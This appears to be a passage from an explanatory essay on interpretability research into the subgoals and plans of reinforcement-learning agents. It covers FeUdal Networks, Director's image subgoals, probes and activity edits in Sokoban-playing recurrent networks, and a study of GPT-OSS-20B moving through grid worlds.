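A person can't read such a subgoal directly, so Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for its meaning in the agent's behaviour. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, they searched for the later moment that best matched each subgoal. Many subgoals matched the same few moments, including ones at a ladder and at the key. In the submarine game Seaquest, they gave the worker one fixed subgoal for a whole game. One subgoal made it swim up for air. These tests suggest what some subgoals mean, but only after someone has recorded and interpreted the agent's behaviour.

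The worker also doesn't have to follow its subgoal. It maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the reward from the game, Rᴵ is the total reward for following subgoals, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the two rewards conflict, the worker can pursue the game's reward instead of the subgoal. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that a worker trained only to follow subgoals did worse than one that also received the game's reward, so subgoals were a less complete guide to the better agent's actions.

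Director, an agent introduced by Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, makes its subgoals easier to inspect. It learns a model of the world that compresses what the agent sees into 1,024 numbers and can turn such numbers back into an image. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a subgoal g in this form, and a person can look at the corresponding picture. The worker's reward for arriving in state s is

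(g · s) / m²

where m is the length of the longer of the two vectors. The reward is 1 if s equals g, and 0.5 if s points the same way but is half as long. In the standard version, the worker receives no other reward, so its subgoals have a closer connection to its behaviour than those of FeUdal Networks.

Some of the pictures are easy to understand. In a maze, the manager first asked for a view of a purple wall, then for the object that gave the reward. In the survival game Crafter, it asked for more wood in the inventory, and for a cave or small island as night fell. Other pictures need more interpretation:

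- For a two-legged walker, the subgoal was a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues suspect that it also specified a high speed, which a still image can't show.
- In another maze, the subgoal was the animation that plays when the agent collects the reward and jumps to a new place. An observer has to know the game to see that the agent is after the reward.

A picture also shows a whole scene without marking which parts matter. If the parcel robot's subgoal were an image of the key in its gripper beside a blue wall, a person couldn't tell whether the wall was part of the subgoal. Hafner and colleagues suggest letting the manager specify only the relevant parts of the state. They didn't test how well people could predict the agent's behavior from its pictures.

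Subgoals in ordinary language avoid some of these problems. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) used data from people solving tasks in a simulated 3D world to teach an agent subgoals in words. The agent outperformed both agents that imitated experts and hierarchical agents that learned without the human data. Making subgoals readable doesn't have to make an agent worse, although the worker could still do something other than what the words describe.

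### Reading a plan from a network

An agent may also have a plan that nobody designed it to report. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent called DRC, a recurrent network that carries internal activity from one step to the next. It has no subgoal stack, no explicit model of the world and no built-in planning procedure.

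Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activity. For each square of the puzzle, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the visible puzzle. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

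To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that the short route looked unused and the first step of the long one looked planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers, and the random edits serve as a comparison.

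| Route that the researchers changed | Edits based on the probes | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that the decoded plan affects behaviour. But Bush and colleagues made the levels by hand for this purpose, and they had to keep suppressing the short route at every step. They leave open whether other kinds of agents learn to plan in less suitable environments.

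*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard levels. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The researchers also looked for something closer to a subgoal, namely which box the agent would deal with next and which target it would fill next. In the table, the F1 score measures how well a probe predicts, with 100 being perfect. "Best case" counts an edit as successful if the researchers could get the agent to make at least one of the alternative choices.

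| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next box was fairly easy to read, but changing it had little effect. It may be a by-product of the planned moves rather than something the agent uses to choose them. An observer who treated it as the current subgoal could predict the agent's behavior reasonably well but still fail to redirect the agent. Even a successful edit usually didn't last. When the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent generally made a better one and followed it.

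The probes also helped explain behaviour that looks pointless from the agent's moves alone. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty. During these circles, the accuracy of its decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other games. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. It seems to have circled to gain time to plan.

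### Looking for a suspended subgoal

A plan of future moves is more like a list than a stack. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a task that waits while another finishes. They examined the 96 channels in the same kind of network. Each channel is a grid with one number for each square, and 59 of the channels represent planned paths. In a typical path channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction.

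Some of these channels cover the next ten or so steps, while others cover moves further ahead. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel can represent the second move well before the first happens. Once the first box has moved, the network transfers the second move to a short-term channel. Planned directions compete only in the short-term channels, so the second move doesn't interfere with the first.

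This is the closest these studies come to a suspended subgoal, but it isn't a stack. The agent doesn't move the first box to help with the second, and it doesn't return to a task it had interrupted. The channels store what should happen later but don't record the purpose of the current move.

There is good evidence that the network uses these channels. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's action 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the best-case edits with the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, direct edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the earlier probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with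 the plan. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks, all trained on the same game.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) looks for subgoals more directly. Its models were trained only to predict an agent's next action in a grid world, yet a linear probe could identify the agent's current subgoal from their activations. The current subgoal corresponds to the top entry of a stack, and the probe's task doesn't include the goals below it.

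With language models, even a short plan is hard to decode. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid worlds one step at a time. A probe of the model's activity located the goal to within two squares on average. Another predicted the next action 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about its move, but got five actions in a row right only about 7% of the time at best. Guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, so the activity contains some information about later steps. Changing the activity in a single layer didn't affect what the model did, and the researchers had to change all layers at once to have an effect.

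Arghal and colleagues also gave the model a task much like the parcel robot's, with a key, a locked door and a goal behind it. The model succeeded every time, but when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. An observer who saw it fetch the key might reasonably conclude that it had a door to open. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They used their probes only on tasks without a key, so it is unknown whether the model represents getting the key as a step towards opening the door.
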